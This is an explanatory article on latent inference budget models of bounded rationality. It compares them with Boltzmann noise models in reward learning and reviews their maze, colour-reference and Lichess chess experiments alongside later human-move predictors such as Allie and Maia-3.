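# Latent inference budget models and the prediction of human chess moves

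## Why a model of human error matters for inferring goals

A latent inference budget model (L-IBM) is a model of behaviour in which a hidden variable sets how many steps an agent, whether a person or a machine, searches before acting. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) introduced the approach and tested it on simulated routes through mazes, people's descriptions of colours and human moves in online chess. In the mazes, where the simulated agents were built to search this way, L-IBM predicted 44% of next steps, against 20% for the Boltzmann model, the usual model of imperfect choice. The two performed about equally on the colour task. In chess, with budgets fitted to groups of players of similar rating, L-IBM did slightly better than an existing search-based method, matching the human move in 44.17% of positions against 43.77%.

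### Working back from actions to goals

The method belongs to reward learning, which infers what someone wants from their behaviour or feedback. A reward function describes what an agent wants by giving a numerical score to states or actions. A policy is the rule by which the agent acts, usually a probability for each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This suits chess well, because 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw completely specifies the aim. Most tasks are harder to specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows an example from earlier work of a robot that has to scramble an egg, a task with no obvious reward function.

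Reward learning works backwards from actions to goals. An observer watches actions, assumes a rule that connects goals to actions, and asks which goals would have made those actions likely. When the actions are demonstrations, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

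The goals inferred from a person's behaviour depend on the rule they are assumed to use when choosing actions. A driver who takes the slow road may like the view or may never have thought of the fast road, and the trip looks the same either way. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that many pairings of a reward function with a planning process can produce the same behaviour.

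People have bounded rationality, meaning they pursue their goals with limited time, memory or computation, so they sometimes choose an option that is worse by their own standards than one they passed over. An observer who assumes that every choice is the person's best option will mistake such errors for preferences. Jacob told MIT News, in *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior of humans*, that if a system had seen how a person errs, it could step in before the next mistake and offer something better. An assistant that took the earlier mistakes for preferences would help the person repeat them.

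### The Boltzmann model

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to treat them as noise around the best choice. In the Boltzmann model the probability of an action rises exponentially with its true value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer computes the exponential for every available action and divides each by their sum. β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better options. At β = 0, the values make no difference and every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

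If two options are worth 1.0 and 0.5 and β is 2, the exponentials are exp(2.0), about 7.39, and exp(1.0), about 2.72, which add up to 10.11. The agent therefore chooses the better option with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%, and the worse one about 27% of the time.

Now suppose that finding the better option takes two steps of search in one version of the problem and twenty in another, with the options still worth 1.0 and 0.5. The formula gives 73% in both versions because it uses only β and the two values. Jacob and colleagues single out this limitation. The probability depends on an action's true value but ignores how much work it takes to find that value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a related objection. An agent would have to estimate the values of its actions perfectly to follow the formula exactly, which is a strange requirement for a model of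 limited minds.

### The two stars

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of an agent in a maze that can contain a blue star and an orange star.

1. The agent moves to the blue star, so the blue star is worth something to it.
2. Both stars are available and the orange one is easy to find. The agent goes to the orange star.
3. Both stars are available again, but finding the way to the orange one now takes a harder search. The agent goes to the blue star.

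The best route to the orange star is as long in the third case as in the second, so distance does not explain why the agent skips it in the third. No fixed pair of different rewards makes all three routes optimal either, because the second route requires orange to be worth more than blue and the third requires the reverse. A limit on search explains all three routes. An agent that looks only a few positions ahead finds the orange star in the second maze but misses it in the third, and each time it heads for the best reward it has found.

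With the values from the earlier calculation, 1.0 for orange and 0.5 for blue, a Boltzmann agent goes to the orange star 73% of the time in both the easy maze and the hard one. It has about a 20% chance of choosing orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one, but it would not do so regularly. Now consider an agent that always makes those two choices. An observer who sees it in both mazes equally often and fits the Boltzmann formula to its behavior will estimate a 50% probability for each star. That estimate describes an agent that has no preference or acts at random, and it predicts the choice in either maze no better than a coin toss would.

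To address this, more elaborate models in the Boltzmann family let β change with the situation, so the observer could suppose that the agent is noisier in the hard maze. But lowering β only moves the 73% towards 50%. The formula never makes blue the more likely choice as long as the orange star is worth more and β is not negative. A search that stops too early can make the agent repeat the same mistake every time, rather than err at random.

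Short search can also look like a preference. An observer who sees the agent only in the hard maze might begin with two equally credible hypotheses: orange is worth 1.0 and blue 0.5, or the other way round. With β at 2, each trip to the blue star is about 2.7 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. After three such trips the odds are 20 to 1, and the observer is 95% sure that the agent prefers blue. Further trips through the same maze make the observer more confident in this error. An assistant relying on this conclusion would clear the way to the blue star. If it inferred a short search instead, it could give the agent a hint to move right at the start of the route, as Jacob and colleagues suggest.

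Limits on attention can cause the same confusion as limits on search. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice, and considers an observer who wrongly assumes that the driver attends to everything. The observer may still find a reward function that fits the driving tolerably well. In the paper's comparison, this function could include a bonus for visiting the ice.

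### Limited search as an older idea

The idea that people search a little and then act goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the all-calculating "economic man" of standard theory with a chooser who had the information and computing power of a real organism. Chess was one of his examples. In a 1953 draft of the paper, he wrote that a player needs to find only a "good" move, not the "best" one. Sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon worked through two such positions and found that a player could get by examining fewer than 100 lines, by looking for a continuation that leads to a clearly won position and checking the opponent's replies to it.

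Simon's decision-maker stops searching once it finds a satisfactory option. In their work on game-playing programs, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald instead treated every step of search as a decision with its own expected value (*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, 1989). Their Othello program soundly beat a conventional search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. This approach is based on the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing.

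Under this definition, the agent's choice between the two stars can seem sensible. Suppose the agent expects further search to improve its choice by 0.5, the difference between the stars, and each step carries a penalty of 0.03. Two steps carry a total penalty of 0.06, so they are well worth taking. Twenty steps carry a penalty of 0.60, which is more than the improvement, so the agent does better to settle for blue even though it still prefers orange.

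However, deciding when to stop searching also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing the right computations is often harder than solving the problem they are meant for. L-IBM doesn't have to make that choice for the agent, because it infers from behaviour how long the search ran without specifying why it stopped there.

### Why reward learning settled on noise

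Researchers knew of these ideas when they built the first reward-learning systems, but they mostly chose the Boltzmann model, for good reasons. The formula was already common in psychology and economics, and it has more than one justification. Rawat and Rust explain that, in economics, it follows if people choose what is best for them but the analyst cannot see every consideration that moves them, so their rational choices look random. It also follows if the analyst cautiously picks the most evenly spread probabilities that still agree with the observed behaviour. An early application of this second approach, to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

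Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula could cover most of the evidence that people give a robot about their wishes. The analyst specifies which options the person had and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown; for a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have taken. Someone who presses the off switch has also made a choice, preferring a robot that stays where it is to one that carries on, and the robot can learn that its plan was a bad one. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed, the observer can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them together.

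Jeon and colleagues also derived the Boltzmann formula for a "satisficing" agent, a term associated with Simon's work. Here it means an agent whose choices come, on average, within a set distance of the best reward. This gives the Boltzmann model some claim to be a theory of bounded rationality, though it keeps Simon's idea of a good-enough result and leaves out the search that produced the result and the point at which the search stopped.

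The Boltzmann model is a reasonable choice for many purposes. It has a single parameter to set, is comparatively easy to compute with, and needs no theory of how people plan. The alternatives require the researcher to specify a planning process. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) presents a system that can infer goals even from plans that backtrack or fail irreversibly, but the system needs an explicit program for how the agent is assumed to plan. L-IBM likewise needs a specified search procedure. If people plan very differently from that procedure, a budget measured in its steps may mean very little, and random noise could be the safer assumption. Noise is probably also adequate when finding the options takes no effort and people only make occasional slips.

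The noise model remains the default. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, normally relies on it, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. According to Kim and colleagues, standard inverse reinforcement learning still assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future before choosing with Boltzmann probabilities. Jeon and colleagues themselves warned that when the model of the human is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

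## How the model infers a search budget

To fit an L-IBM, Jacob and colleagues sort the agents into groups, which can be as small as a single agent. They assume that all the agents want the same thing and differ only in how long they search. Each group has its own distribution over budgets. For each action, an agent draws a budget from its group's distribution, searches for that many steps and chooses based on what it has found.

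An observer sees the action but not the budget. To work out how probable the action was, the observer adds up the ways it could have come about, one for each budget:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | budget, reward)

The symbol Σ means "sum over all budgets", and the vertical bar means "given". The first factor comes from the group's distribution, and the second comes from running the search for as many steps as the budget allows with a particular reward function.

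Fitting adjusts the parameters of the reward function, which all the groups share, and those of each group's budget distribution until the observed actions, taken together, are as probable as the computer can make them. The budget behind any one decision is not a parameter, because the model averages over the possible budgets. Fitting does not change the search procedure.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the budget can be 1, 2 or 5 steps, all equally likely beforehand. The agent makes a move that the search procedure would choose with probability 0.2 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.9 after five. The predicted probability of the move is the average, (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.47.

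After seeing the move, the observer can also update the weights on the budgets. Each new weight is that budget's share of the total, 1.4, so the weights become 0.14, 0.21 and 0.64. The move is evidence of a longer search because it is hard to find in fewer than five steps, though an agent that looked one step ahead would still make it one time in five.

Those weights are for a single decision, but the group's distribution over budgets has to fit all of its decisions at once. Suppose the same group makes another move, which has a probability of 0.6 under a budget of 1, 0.3 under a budget of 2 and 0.1 under a budget of 5. With equal weights on the three budgets, the probability of seeing both moves is 0.47 × 0.33, or about 0.16. The best-fitting distribution puts 54% on a budget of 1 and 46% on a budget of 5, which raises that probability to 0.19. A budget of 2 gets no weight because it is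 not the best explanation of either move.

L-IBM describes a group by a distribution of budgets, which suits people who think hard about some decisions and rush others. But because the model draws a new budget at every decision, it cannot represent someone who is in a hurry all afternoon unless the researcher has put the hurried people in a separate group.

If every budget gives a move the same probability, observing that move does not change the weights. Obvious moves therefore provide no information about how long a player searched. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of task affects this kind of inference. They simulated agents that paid to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then chose a path through it, and tried to infer whether each agent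 planned one, two or three levels ahead. In a two-level tree, the inference was right a third of the time, which is chance. In a five-level tree, it was right every time in one test and 69% of the time in another that used many simulated datasets. The observer in these simulations already knew the rewards, whereas L-IBM may have to infer them from the same behaviour.

A fitted budget may also reflect limits that have little to do with search. *More Than Irrational* (2025) cites L-IBM as one explanation of irrational behaviour and offers bounded memory as another. An agent that forgets what it has found could look like one that never searched far enough. Dubey and colleagues also gave their agents memories of different sizes and tried to infer memory and planning depth together. Over many simulated datasets, they got both right 80% of the time in a four-level tree and 17% of the time, again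 chance, in the shallowest tree. The two limits can therefore be told apart in some tasks if the model includes both, but L-IBM includes only the length of the search.

### Anytime algorithms

The sum over budgets seems to require a lot of computation, with a separate search for every possible budget. If the budgets run from 1 to 100, those searches would take 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps for a single decision. The computer would have to repeat them for every decision in the data, and again whenever fitting changed the reward function.

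Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still give a usable answer. Dean and Boddy coined the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). One of their examples was a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. It may have a long time for one object and very little for the next, so it needs a method that always has an answer ready and improves it when there is more time. Dean and Boddy also wanted to be able to pause and resume the method with almost no overhead.

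A single 100-step run of such an algorithm includes every shorter search, so the computer can record the action favoured after each step and get all 100 answers from one run. The formal definition that Jacob and colleagues use requires a sequence of intermediate states, each computed from the previous one in constant time and each sufficient to choose an action. It doesn't require later answers to be better, which suits a model of people because they sometimes abandon a good idea after thinking longer.

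The saving depends on the assumption that the first five steps of a person's 100-step search are the same as a five-step search. A chess player with ten seconds left may look only at checks and captures, while the same player with ten minutes may begin by forming a plan. An L-IBM built on one search procedure may therefore be wrong to treat the player's hurried thinking as the first part of the longer search.

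### The maze test

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents whose budgets they had set themselves. Each agent starts at a random position in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward, and moves north, east, south or west. It judges a position by a weighted average of the exits' rewards:

value = Σ (reward × weight) / Σ weight, where weight = exp(−distance × reward)

Here Σ means a sum over the five exits. The distance counts squares on the grid and ignores walls, so an exit on the far side of a wall seems close. Search partly corrects this, because an agent with a budget of 5 looks at the positions it could actually reach in five moves and values each direction by the best of those positions that lies that way. It then picks a direction by applying the Boltzmann formula to these estimates instead of the true values.

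An invented maze shows what the budget does. An agent stands in a corridor where an exit one step west is worth 1 and an exit three steps east is worth 2. With a budget of 1, the agent values west at 1.00 and east at 1.12, and it goes east 53% of the time. With a budget of 3, its search reaches the better exit. If paths end at an exit, the agent then values east at 1.98 and west at 1.00, and it goes east 73% of the time.

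The researchers created five agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and recorded the agents' routes. They fitted L-IBM to these routes and used it to predict the agents' next actions in positions outside the fitting data. L-IBM's accuracy was 44%, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, 16% for a model with its depth fixed at 20 and 5% for one with its depth fixed at 0. L-IBM recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the noise levels that the Boltzmann model inferred for the five agents did not differ significantly.

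The maze data came from the same model that the researchers then fitted. They already knew the search procedure and how the agents judged positions, so they had to infer only the rewards and budgets. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the maze a "pedagogical example" under ideal conditions. The result shows that the method can recover budgets when all its assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that any person or animal plans this way.

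The ranking of the models is clear enough, but scores such as the 44% are hard to interpret. Jacob and colleagues describe them as "exact-match" accuracy in predicting the next action, but they do not explain what has to match. Someone guessing at random among four directions would be right 25% of the time, and more often where walls block some directions. Yet the weakest model scored 5%, and even the Boltzmann model scored below 25%. If a match required two correct steps in a row, random guessing would score about 6%, but nothing in the paper indicates that it did.

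The Boltzmann model may also have been a weak baseline. In this comparison, it valued each direction by the best exit that any complete route starting that way could reach, with no penalty for length. If routes could double back, every direction would eventually lead to the best exit, so the model would give all directions the same value and therefore equal probability. Its noise parameter would then have no effect on its predictions, which would explain why the inferred noise was much the same for all five agents. The paper does not specify whether routes could double back. A Boltzmann model with a penalty for each step would have been a stronger baseline.

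Jacob and colleagues suggest that L-IBM's remaining errors come entirely from its inferred rewards, since its inferred budgets were nearly right. That seems too strong, because the agents choose their directions at random, so even an observer who knew every reward and budget would mispredict some of their moves. In the corridor above, such an observer would be wrong 27% of the time about the agent with a budget of 3. The paper gives no figures for how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, although inferring rewards was one of the test's aims.

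### Describing colours

The next test used human players. Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *Colors in Context*, had recruited 967 participants online and paired them for a game. Both players see three patches of colour, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker types a description and the listener clicks a patch. After discarding unfinished games and some others, Monroe and colleagues had 948 games with 46,994 rounds. Listeners chose correctly 97% of the time when the three colours were far apart, 90% when one of the other colours was close to the target, and 83% when all three were close together.

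In this experiment, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A literal speaker uses any description that is true of the target, while a pragmatic speaker considers how the listener will interpret it. Monroe and colleagues illustrate the difference with three patches and three words. "Blue" fits patches 1 and 2, "teal" fits only patch 2, and "dull" fits patches 1 and 3.

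1. A literal listener who hears "blue" picks patch 1 or patch 2 with equal probability. "Teal" always leads to patch 2.
2. A pragmatic speaker who means patch 2 therefore says "teal" 67% of the time and "blue" 33%. For patch 1, "blue" and "dull" work equally well, so the speaker uses each half the time.
3. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the 50% for patch 1 with the 33% for patch 2, and picks patch 1 with probability 60%. A speaker who meant patch 2 would probably have said "teal".

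The players can repeat this reasoning for as many rounds as they can manage. Each round starts from the result of the previous one, which makes the process an anytime algorithm. Since real players use far more than three words, Jacob and colleagues replaced the word list with a small neural network that reads the description, sees all three colours and predicts the target. They trained the network and the budget distributions together. The model had to infer which colour the speaker meant. The reward was already known, because both players want the listener to click on the right patch.

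Jacob and colleagues grouped the data in two ways. One version had a budget distribution for each of the three difficulty levels, and the other had one for each of six skill groups, formed by ranking pairs of players by how often they won. The rival model always used one round of reasoning and fitted Boltzmann noise in the speaker's choice of words. The researchers tested every model on predicting the speaker's target and, in an appendix, the patch the listener clicked.

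| Model | Speaker's target (%) | Listener's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, no reasoning | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| One round of reasoning | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| Boltzmann noise, by skill | 83.9 | 82.3 |
| L-IBM, by skill | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Boltzmann noise, by difficulty | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| L-IBM, by difficulty | 82.7 | 82.1 |

With grouping by skill, L-IBM did better than the noise model by 0.1 points on the speaker's target and 0.8 on the listener's choice. With grouping by difficulty, it did worse than the noise model by 0.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. On the speaker's target, it also did worse than the literal model, which includes no reasoning about the other player.

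Most of these gaps are small for the amount of data. The researchers tested on a tenth of the rounds, about 4,700, so a difference of 0.1 points is about five rounds. At 84% accuracy, a sample that size gives a standard error of about half a point. The speaker results are best read as a tie between the two approaches. The listener results give more support to modelling the players' reasoning in some form, since every model that did so beat the literal one by at least 1.4 points, but they don't favour budgets over noise in general.

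There was little room for any model to stand out, because the literal network already saw all three colours and could learn from the data that people use "blue" differently when there is a bluer patch beside it. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) reported similarly close scores on this dataset with another method: 83.34% for a literal listener, 83.41% for standard pragmatic reasoning and 83.62% for its own model. Monroe and colleagues' original literal listener read the description without seeing the other colours, and they gained more by adding to it. Their best combination reached 87.0% on their test rounds, up from 85.1%, while human listeners scored 91.1%. They divided the data differently, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that scores above 84% were possible.

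Jacob and colleagues emphasize the inferred budgets more than the models' accuracy. When they grouped the data by skill, the weakest pairs looked like purely literal speakers, and stronger pairs looked like a mixture of literal and pragmatic ones. When they grouped it by difficulty, pragmatic speakers appeared only in the hardest condition. The inferred noise levels did not show such a clear pattern. When they fitted the models to listeners' choices, the weakest pairs again had a smaller share of pragmatic reasoning than the stronger ones.

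These patterns are plausible. People have more reason to think about their listener when the colours are nearly identical, and Monroe and colleagues found that speakers wrote longer descriptions in those rounds, averaging 3.3 words against 1.7 when the colours were far apart. But the pattern by difficulty should be treated with caution, because it comes from the version of L-IBM that predicted the speaker's target worst of all the models in the table. The pattern by skill has another possible explanation. Pairs who often win presumably write clearer descriptions, and one round of reasoning tends to make the model's predictions more confident, as in the step from 50% to 60% for "blue". A higher budget might therefore fit the stronger pairs better because their descriptions are clearer, even if the speakers did not reason more about their listeners.

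As far as Jacob and colleagues know, theirs was the first model of this type to infer individual differences among speakers. But it inferred differences between six groups of speaker-listener pairs, so a careful speaker with a careless listener could end up in a low group. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, had already found that in a similar game, a model that let people differ in their depth of reasoning predicted the data better than one that treated everybody alike, especially for listeners. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, one of Franke and Degen's experiments had 51 listeners, who found the target in 77% of the simple trials and 57% of the complex ones. Individual listeners were fairly consistent. In each type of trial, they either guessed between the two likely candidates or chose the target at least 75% of the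 time.

*High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* warns that people may do well in these games without reasoning successfully, and recommends asking them how they reached their answers. The data from Monroe and colleagues' players include only messages and clicks, so nobody can check the inferred budgets against what the players were thinking.

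## What the chess experiment found

For the third experiment, Jacob and colleagues used moves that people had played on Lichess, a free chess site. Both players want to win, so the researchers didn't infer a reward function. They used L-IBM to predict people's moves and to estimate how much search the players did to choose them.

### A player model that searches

The model starts from a neural network that outputs a policy prior, which gives a probability for each move before any search, and a value, which estimates how well the game will turn out for the player. Jacob and colleagues trained the network on 5,974,872 moves from January 2019 and used the same network for players of every strength.

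Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the most promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates the value of that position.
3. The search carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average value of each move on it.

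Each pass adds one position to the tree, and the inference budget is the number of passes. MCTS is an anytime algorithm because every pass builds on the tree left by the one before. The most promising move is the one with the highest score:

score = value + c × prior × √(visits to all moves) / (visits to this move + 1)

Here c is the exploration constant, which the paper writes as β_puct. As c increases, the search favours moves with a high prior probability that it has rarely tried over moves that have turned out well so far.

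In an invented example, the search has made 16 visits from a position, seven each to moves A and B and two to other moves. A has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.50, while B has a prior of 0.1 and an average value of 0.60. If c is 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/8 = 0.80 and B scores 0.60 + 0.1 × 4/8 = 0.65, so the next pass explores A. If c is 0.2, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.61, so the next pass explores B.

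When the search ends, the model gives every legal move a probability that depends on the move's prior, its value and the exploration constant c. As c grows without limit, the model plays according to the prior, and at c = 0 it always picks the move with the highest value.

The experiment compared L-IBM, which fits a distribution over budgets for each group of players, with a model that fits a distribution over c instead. Jacob and colleagues describe the second approach as the most successful existing one and say it falls outside the Boltzmann framework. In their abstract, they list chess among three tasks in which L-IBM matches or outperforms Boltzmann models, but the chess experiment did not include a Boltzmann model.

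The budget and the exploration constant, c, have partly overlapping effects. In the formula for the final choice, the weight on the prior is roughly proportional to c divided by the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget reduces the prior's influence about as much as halving c. But a longer search also improves the values, whereas changing c only affects which moves a search of the same length explores and how much weight its results get. The overlap gives some reason to expect the two models to make similar predictions.

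### A small gain in accuracy

Jacob and colleagues took a second sample of Lichess moves from February 2019 and used 50,000 to fit the budgets and 12,040 to test the predictions. The players came from three bands of Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results: 800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The researchers grouped the moves in three ways: by the player's rating, by the opponent's rating and by time control, which ranged from under half a minute to 25 minutes or more per game.

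They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top prediction is the move the human played. The network alone scored 42.06%. Adding a search with a fixed budget of 100 raised this to 43.64%. The models fitted to groups did as follows:

| Grouping | Rival, fitting c (%) | L-IBM (%) | Gap in points | Gap in moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's rating | 43.77 | 44.17 | 0.40 | 48 |
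| Opponent's rating | 43.84 | 44.17 | 0.33 | 40 |
| Time control | 43.61 | 44.15 | 0.54 | 65 |

At 44% accuracy on 12,040 moves, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 12,040), or about 0.45 percentage points. The gaps between L-IBM and the competing model are about the same size. But both models were tested on the same positions, so an unusually easy sample would have raised both scores. The gap between them is therefore less uncertain than either score alone.

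A paired test would account for this by counting only the positions where exactly one of the two models was right. Suppose these were 5% of the test positions, or about 600. If the models were equally good, the gap between them would have a standard error of √600, or about 24 moves. The 48-move gap in the first row would then be two standard errors, barely enough to meet the usual 95% standard. The same gap would be convincing if the percentage were 2% and unconvincing if it were 10%. The paper reports neither this percentage nor a paired test. A small real advantage is plausible, since L-IBM and its rival use the same network and search procedure and may well have agreed on most moves.

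L-IBM performed best in all three groupings, but this is weaker evidence than three independent results because the groupings divide the same data in different ways. The evidence that search itself helps is stronger. The fixed-budget search correctly predicted about 190 more moves than the network alone, which would be a clear difference even if exactly one of the two methods had been right in a fifth of the positions.

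It is also unclear how much grouping the players improved the predictions. L-IBM scored almost the same however the researchers divided the players. They did not report a version with one budget distribution for all players, so the gain over the fixed budget of 100 might come from averaging over several search lengths rather than from differences between groups.

### Whether the budget measures thinking

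The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The exploration constant showed a weaker trend. It was lower for stronger players and when players had more time, which gave the search more weight relative to the prior. Jacob and colleagues conclude that stronger players rely more on search.

Other research gives this some support. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.49 million Lichess games using Stockfish, a strong chess program. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish chose at search depth 1 with the move it chose at about depth 15. They defined the benefit of computation as the increase in the estimated chance of winning from playing the second move instead of the first. In all 11 time controls, players took longer over moves where this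 benefit was larger. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players.

This suggests that people search more where it helps, and that stronger players are better at recognising when it will. But L-IBM draws budgets that do not depend on the position, so if a player spends a second on an obvious recapture and a minute on a difficult sacrifice, the model would represent the difference as random variation in effort.

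Search depth is difficult to measure in chess because the game is complex. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a simpler board game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a search model to people's moves and found that players searched deeper as they improved and when they had more time per move. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the model has a stopping parameter that controls how far the search tree grows, and its average value for these players corresponded to 636 rounds of search, or a depth of about five moves. This parameter closely resembles an inference budget, and it changed with skill and time in the same way as the budgets in chess.

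Players improve at more than search as they gain skill, however. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) reports that psychologists still debate whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. On the second view, a master sees a good move at once because the position resembles many others the master has seen. L-IBM has trouble separating the two explanations because it uses the same prior for every player.

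Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, because most players overlook it, and a search of 100 positions raises this to 60%. If a group of experts recognises the pattern and plays the move 60% of the time without searching, the model would still assign them a budget of about 100 positions. The budget would measure how far the group departs from the average player towards better moves, and some of that difference may not come from search.

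The lowest budget, zero, gives the moves of a typical player in the network's training data. Because the budget can't go lower, it can't account for the additional mistakes of a beginner who plays worse than that player.

Earlier work on Maia, a family of networks trained to predict human moves, also suggests that weak players don't just play like strong players who search less. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports tests of Stockfish limited to depths from 1 to 15. These versions matched only about 35–40% of human moves, and all of them predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. If weak players simply looked less far ahead, the shallowest version should have predicted them better than the stronger players. The test is not decisive, since even at depth 1 Stockfish judges positions very differently from a beginner. A version of Maia trained on players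 rated around 1100 predicted over half of their moves without any search. When players made terrible blunders, Maia also predicted the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. These results support the idea behind L-IBM that human errors are not just noise, but they don't show that short searches cause them.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a later version of Maia that adjusts its predictions to a player's rating. They used over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating level. Retraining only the network's output layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest level from 14.4% to 82.8%.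 The network evidently still contained the information needed for better moves when it predicted bad ones.

Maia-2 can reproduce both weak and strong play without running a search at any rating, so differences in moves between rating groups are not enough to show that the groups search differently. Maia-2's results don't establish how people differ, because a network can imitate human choices without copying human thinking.

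Jacob and colleagues checked the inferred budgets against time controls but not against the time players spent on individual moves. Russek and colleagues' study shows that Lichess records the clock after each move, so a more direct test is possible. If the budget measures thinking, moves that L-IBM attributes to a long search should have taken longer than other moves by players of the same rating in the same time control. Starting from a separate prior for each rating group would also help. If the budgets still rose with rating, pattern recognition would be a less likely explanation.

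### Search in later models of human play

Jacob later helped build Allie, a chess program that uses recorded thinking times. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes (*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). Allie predicts a person's next move, how long the person will think about it and the result of the game. Its predicted times correlated with the real ones at about 0.70. Allie then runs MCTS for a number of steps proportional to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50 steps per move.

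Search slightly increased Allie's accuracy in predicting human moves, from 55.7% to 55.9%. A constant 50 steps of search did just as well as an adaptive number. The adaptive version was more accurate than the version without search at ratings of about 2300 and up, which is above the highest band in the L-IBM experiment.

The adaptive search was much more useful for matching people's playing strength. Zhang and colleagues ran several versions of Allie and a Maia program in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. They measured calibration error, the difference between a program's performance rating against a group of players and the group's average rating. The mean error was 127 points for Allie without search, 80 with a constant search and 49 with the adaptive one. Against players rated 2500, the three versions performed at 2136, 2318 and 2528. These results support varying search with human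 thinking time, though Allie learned that time from the clock and L-IBM has to infer its budgets from moves.

Maia-3 has since overtaken Allie without using search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared the main models on the 884,049 positions that Allie's developers had used:

| Model | Search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | No | 51.6 |
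| Maia-2 | No | 52.0 |
| Allie | No | 55.7 |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9 |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1 |

Maia-3 outscores Allie with search by 1.2 points, six times what Allie gained from searching. It has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie and represents each square of the board separately. It also uses the seven previous positions, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues found that this substantially improved its predictions.

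L-IBM's 44% and Maia-3's 57% come from very different tests. The table uses only positions from blitz games. It leaves out the first moves of each game, which players may have memorised, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Jacob and colleagues used games at every speed and mention no such exclusions. Their network was also small and learned from about 6 million moves, while Allie was trained on 91 million games, which contain billions of moves.

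The choice of test positions alone can change a model's score by about two points. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026. It scored 57.46% on blitz positions with exclusions like those above, and 55.45% on all positions from blitz, faster and slower games. Their own model builds on Maia-3's design and adds the players' remaining time, the time control and the pace of recent moves. It scored 57.88% and 56.79% on the same two sets.

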